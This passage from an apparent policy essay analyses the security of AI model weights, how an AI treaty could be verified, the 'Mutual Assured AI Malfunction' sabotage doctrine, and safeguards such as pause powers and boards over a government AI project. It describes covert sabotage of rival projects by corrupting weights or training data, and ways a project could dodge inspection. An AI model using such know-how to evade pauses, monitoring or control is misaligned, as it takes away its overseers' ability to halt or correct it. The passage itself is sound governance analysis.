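Stolen weights would undermine a halt, because a group with an undeclared copy could go on using and retraining it after everyone else had stopped. Over a long halt, research that reduces the computing needed for training would matter even more. If the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, that amount would fall about 33,000-fold in ten years, and a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take three. A halt would presumably slow this research a great deal, but even if each halving took four times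 as long, the same run would need only about 7,400 chips, which are much easier to hide than 100,000. A long halt would therefore have to restrict research as well as weights and chips.

A treaty also needs a way to detect violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries that distrust each other could verify compliance with an agreement. Some checks cover how a finished model is used, such as whether its operator keeps the required safeguards switched on. Inspectors can check this only if they know about every running copy. One approach that Scher and Thiergart find promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely, but a single stolen copy running elsewhere would defeat this. They therefore list protecting weights among the measures governments need to start on early.

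Some hardware could serve both purposes. Scher and Thiergart describe a cluster of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry a model's answers, but not enough data for the cluster to take part efficiently in a large secret training run. Like the cap on outgoing data in the draft SL5 standard, it would also slow anyone copying out the weights.

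In other ways, inspection and security conflict, because a secure project admits as few outsiders as possible and inspectors have to see what is going on inside. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews with staff to work well, and they would use visits to data centres in place of technology that doesn't exist yet. A strictly compartmented project would normally forbid most of this. A government breaking the agreement could also use security as a pretext to refuse inspections.

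Inspection visits alone would reveal less at a data centre than at a nuclear plant. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features* points out that a data centre contains no physical trace of which calculations its chips have done. A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could help by checking the chip's work without revealing its secrets. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

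Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Protecting weights doesn't answer this objection, because a country that couldn't steal a model could still train its own.

Security can limit the number of countries that must agree. If each party has an independent 80% chance of keeping an agreement, two parties will both keep it 64% of the time, but six will all keep it only 26% of the time. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, with very strong security and export controls on chips, the United States might not need a treaty in the short term, because it could control frontier development through its own laws. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones.

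### Deterrence by sabotage

A voluntary agreement can't stop states from trying to build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter them. They argue that a state would feel endangered by a rival's attempt because the rival could either lose control of the system, putting everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished.

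A state that feared a rival's bid for AI dominance could begin by spying on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training data or weights. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Each government expects this response, so none makes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

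MAIM works only while AI projects are easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think moving a project underground would be a poor way to protect it, because building it would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. They still want governments to agree not to try, since even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival. As a precedent, they cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

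For the same reason, they recommend roughly SL3 rather than the strictest security. Companies could then stop well-resourced terrorists and staff who would leak a model for ideological reasons, but not the most capable states. They say protecting against those states would take years, raise the risk of escalation, and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They consider theft by a superpower less dangerous than publication of the weights, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons.

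This advice is hard to reconcile with the argument about weapons. A state can lose what it steals, just as the NSA lost its own hacking tools, so a project that foreign spies can enter is also a possible source for terrorists. Sabotage is dangerous too, because someone who corrupts a model's weights to make it less capable might also damage the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Theft and sabotage require different kinds of access, however, so a project can block much of one without blocking all of the other.

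| Measure | Effect on theft of the weights | Effect on a rival's ability to sabotage the project |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying very slow | Almost none |
| Two-person approval for work on the weights | Stops a lone insider | Also stops a lone insider from corrupting the model |
| Network with no outside connection | Blocks remote theft | Blocks remote tampering and hides progress, but leaves the power supply exposed |
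| Fortified or underground building | Helps only against physical entry | Makes bombing much harder |

A project could therefore make its weights very hard to steal and still leave a rival able to shut it down by cutting off its electricity, which would preserve much of the deterrent. But the rival would lose its covert options, so its first act of sabotage might have to be an open attack.

Whether stronger defences would provoke an earlier attack depends on how suspicious the rival already is. Suppose the rival thinks a project has a 30% chance of turning out to be a serious threat, and will find out within a year whether it is one. In invented units, the rival loses 100 if it fails to stop a real threat, and loses 20 to retaliation if it commits any act of sabotage. Sabotage now works 80% of the time.

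If the rival attacks immediately, it expects to lose 20 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 26. If it waits and the project stays equally vulnerable, it needs to attack only if the threat proves real, and expects to lose 0.3 × (20 + 0.2 × 100) = 12, so it waits. But if new defences will cut the success rate of sabotage to 20% within the year, it expects to lose 0.3 × (20 + 0.8 × 100) = 30 by waiting, and does better to attack at once. It would still wait if it put the chance of a real threat below 25% instead of at 30%.

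Governments have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme and sometimes held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 2025 the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, including one under a mountain. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States do, so an attack on either country's data centres would be a much graver step.

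MIRI's team doubts that MAIM would be stable, because states would have to see each other's projects clearly and be able to disable a dangerous one before it gave its owner a decisive advantage. Both are easier while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. Scher and Thiergart think several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together, which would give a saboteur more places to find and attack. MIRI's team also thinks that seeing enough of each other's projects might require states to cooperate so much that the result would resemble its own Off Switch.

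MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would recognise, whereas under MAIM it would strike before any attack, on its own judgement that a rival's research has gone too far. AI abilities often grow gradually, so a government might wait too long or mistake an ordinary product for a bid for dominance. A strike may also only delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will give governments a reason to accept inspections, and do not intend it to last for decades.

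MAIM is therefore a reason to be cautious about fortifying data centres and hiding what they do. The deterrent doesn't depend on anyone being able to steal model weights, so it is a poor reason to leave them within reach of foreign spies.

### Who controls a guarded project

If security works, only a few people can use the full abilities of a dangerous model, and outsiders can't see what they use it for. Those people might use it to help make a weapon, or to take or keep political power, for example by spying on opponents.

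*Safety Features* says that stopping a coup by insiders at an American government project might take an emergency shutdown or even military intervention. It also proposes several permanent safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Board | Civilian experts, with legal power from Congress, approve or refuse larger training runs and internal uses of a model |
| Checkpoints | Staff must show that it is safe to go on before training, after pre-training, before internal use and before giving a model more access; a supermajority of the board must agree |
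| Pause by staff | Any member of the technical staff can have a training run halted at once; longer pauses need approval from more senior people |
| Pause by the president | The president can order an immediate halt, which a designated person on site carries out |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules; another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
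| Dissent channel | Staff can challenge a decision before a panel, through a representative who keeps them anonymous |

One model for the board is the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

The power to pause also creates a security risk, since a spy could use it to disrupt the project. *Safety Features* accepts some of this risk and suggests requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour.

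These safeguards would protect better against unsafe models than against the abuse of safe ones. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about its strategic use. A president could use an obedient model against political opponents without the model failing any checkpoint. *Safety Features* leaves the concentration of power outside its scope, though it notes that the problem already exists at the few companies that train frontier models.

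The security system could restrain a project's leaders if someone independent controlled part of it. For example, two-person approval could require a judge's consent for certain uses of the model, and a committee of Congress could receive records that the leaders can't alter. This would slow urgent work, and a leader with the army's support could override it, though it would be hard to do so in secret.

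The opposite remedy is to let powerful models spread. Clymer and colleagues accept that this might strengthen defences against misuse and reduce the concentration of power, but they urge caution about systems that could rapidly become catastrophic. Spreading the weights of a model that gives serious help with biological weapons would reduce the danger from concentrated power but increase the danger of a biological attack. A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by keeping the weights and giving the public filtered access to the model's useful abilities. That doesn't help if the developer reserves its best model for its own use, as the draft SL5 standard expects.

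### Three conclusions from the same premises

People who agree that an AI system could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and that thieves could steal the system, still disagree about whether anyone should build it and, if so, who should.

One option is to leave development with private companies and make them secure. Hendrycks and colleagues support a version of this, with mandatory testing and clear liability. This approach assumes that companies will accept the burden of good security or that a law will make them. It also assumes either that companies can prevent theft by major states or that such theft is tolerable, which depends on how well the states guard what they steal. MIRI's team doubts this arrangement can last because it expects governments to step in once AI seriously affects national security.

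Another option is to move the work into a government project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Safety Features* takes no position on whether this is wise, but it identifies one clear advantage, which is that a single project can set its own rules for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company will overtake it.

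This conclusion assumes that the government can guard the model better than a company can, that its leaders won't abuse it, and that foreign rivals will let the project finish. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the last assumption. They say satellites would easily spot such a site, and China would not sit idle while the United States tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies conduct the largest training runs together at heavily secured sites. He expects such runs to become too expensive for almost any company. He also thinks a shared project could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one led by a single country or company. Involving several governments would make it easier for them to restrain one another, but it would also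 give spies more people to recruit. Belfield says such institutions could take years or decades to build, which is too slow for models that already need protection.

The third conclusion is that developers should not build models that nobody can secure. Under a narrow version of this rule, a developer would wait until its security was strong enough for the model it planned. If SL5 becomes available in 2028 or 2029, the wait could be fairly short. MIRI's team wants a much longer halt because, besides theft, it fears the system itself, and better security would not remove that fear.

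Either version works much better if others stop too. Suppose three companies are about to train equally dangerous models, and each model has a 10% chance of being stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If one company holds back, that chance falls only to 19%. One company's restraint still helps, particularly if its model would have been well ahead of the others, but governments would have to stop all three to remove most of the danger.

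MIRI's team rates four possible futures by how much risk each carries. "Light touch" means private development much as it is today.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

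These ratings are the team's own judgements, and those for the halt apply only once governments have managed to establish one, which the team admits would be difficult. A failed attempt, in which careful developers stopped and others carried on in secret, could be worse than private development under a strict security law. The comparison with a national project depends less on that difficulty. Both futures carry a low risk of misuse, which is the main concern for someone focused on weapons, but the national project adds a high risk of war and of a lasting bad regime.

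Even if a halt succeeded, the companies would still have on their servers the weights of models that can already help make weapons. Unless they deleted every copy, they would have to protect the weights for as long as the halt lasted.
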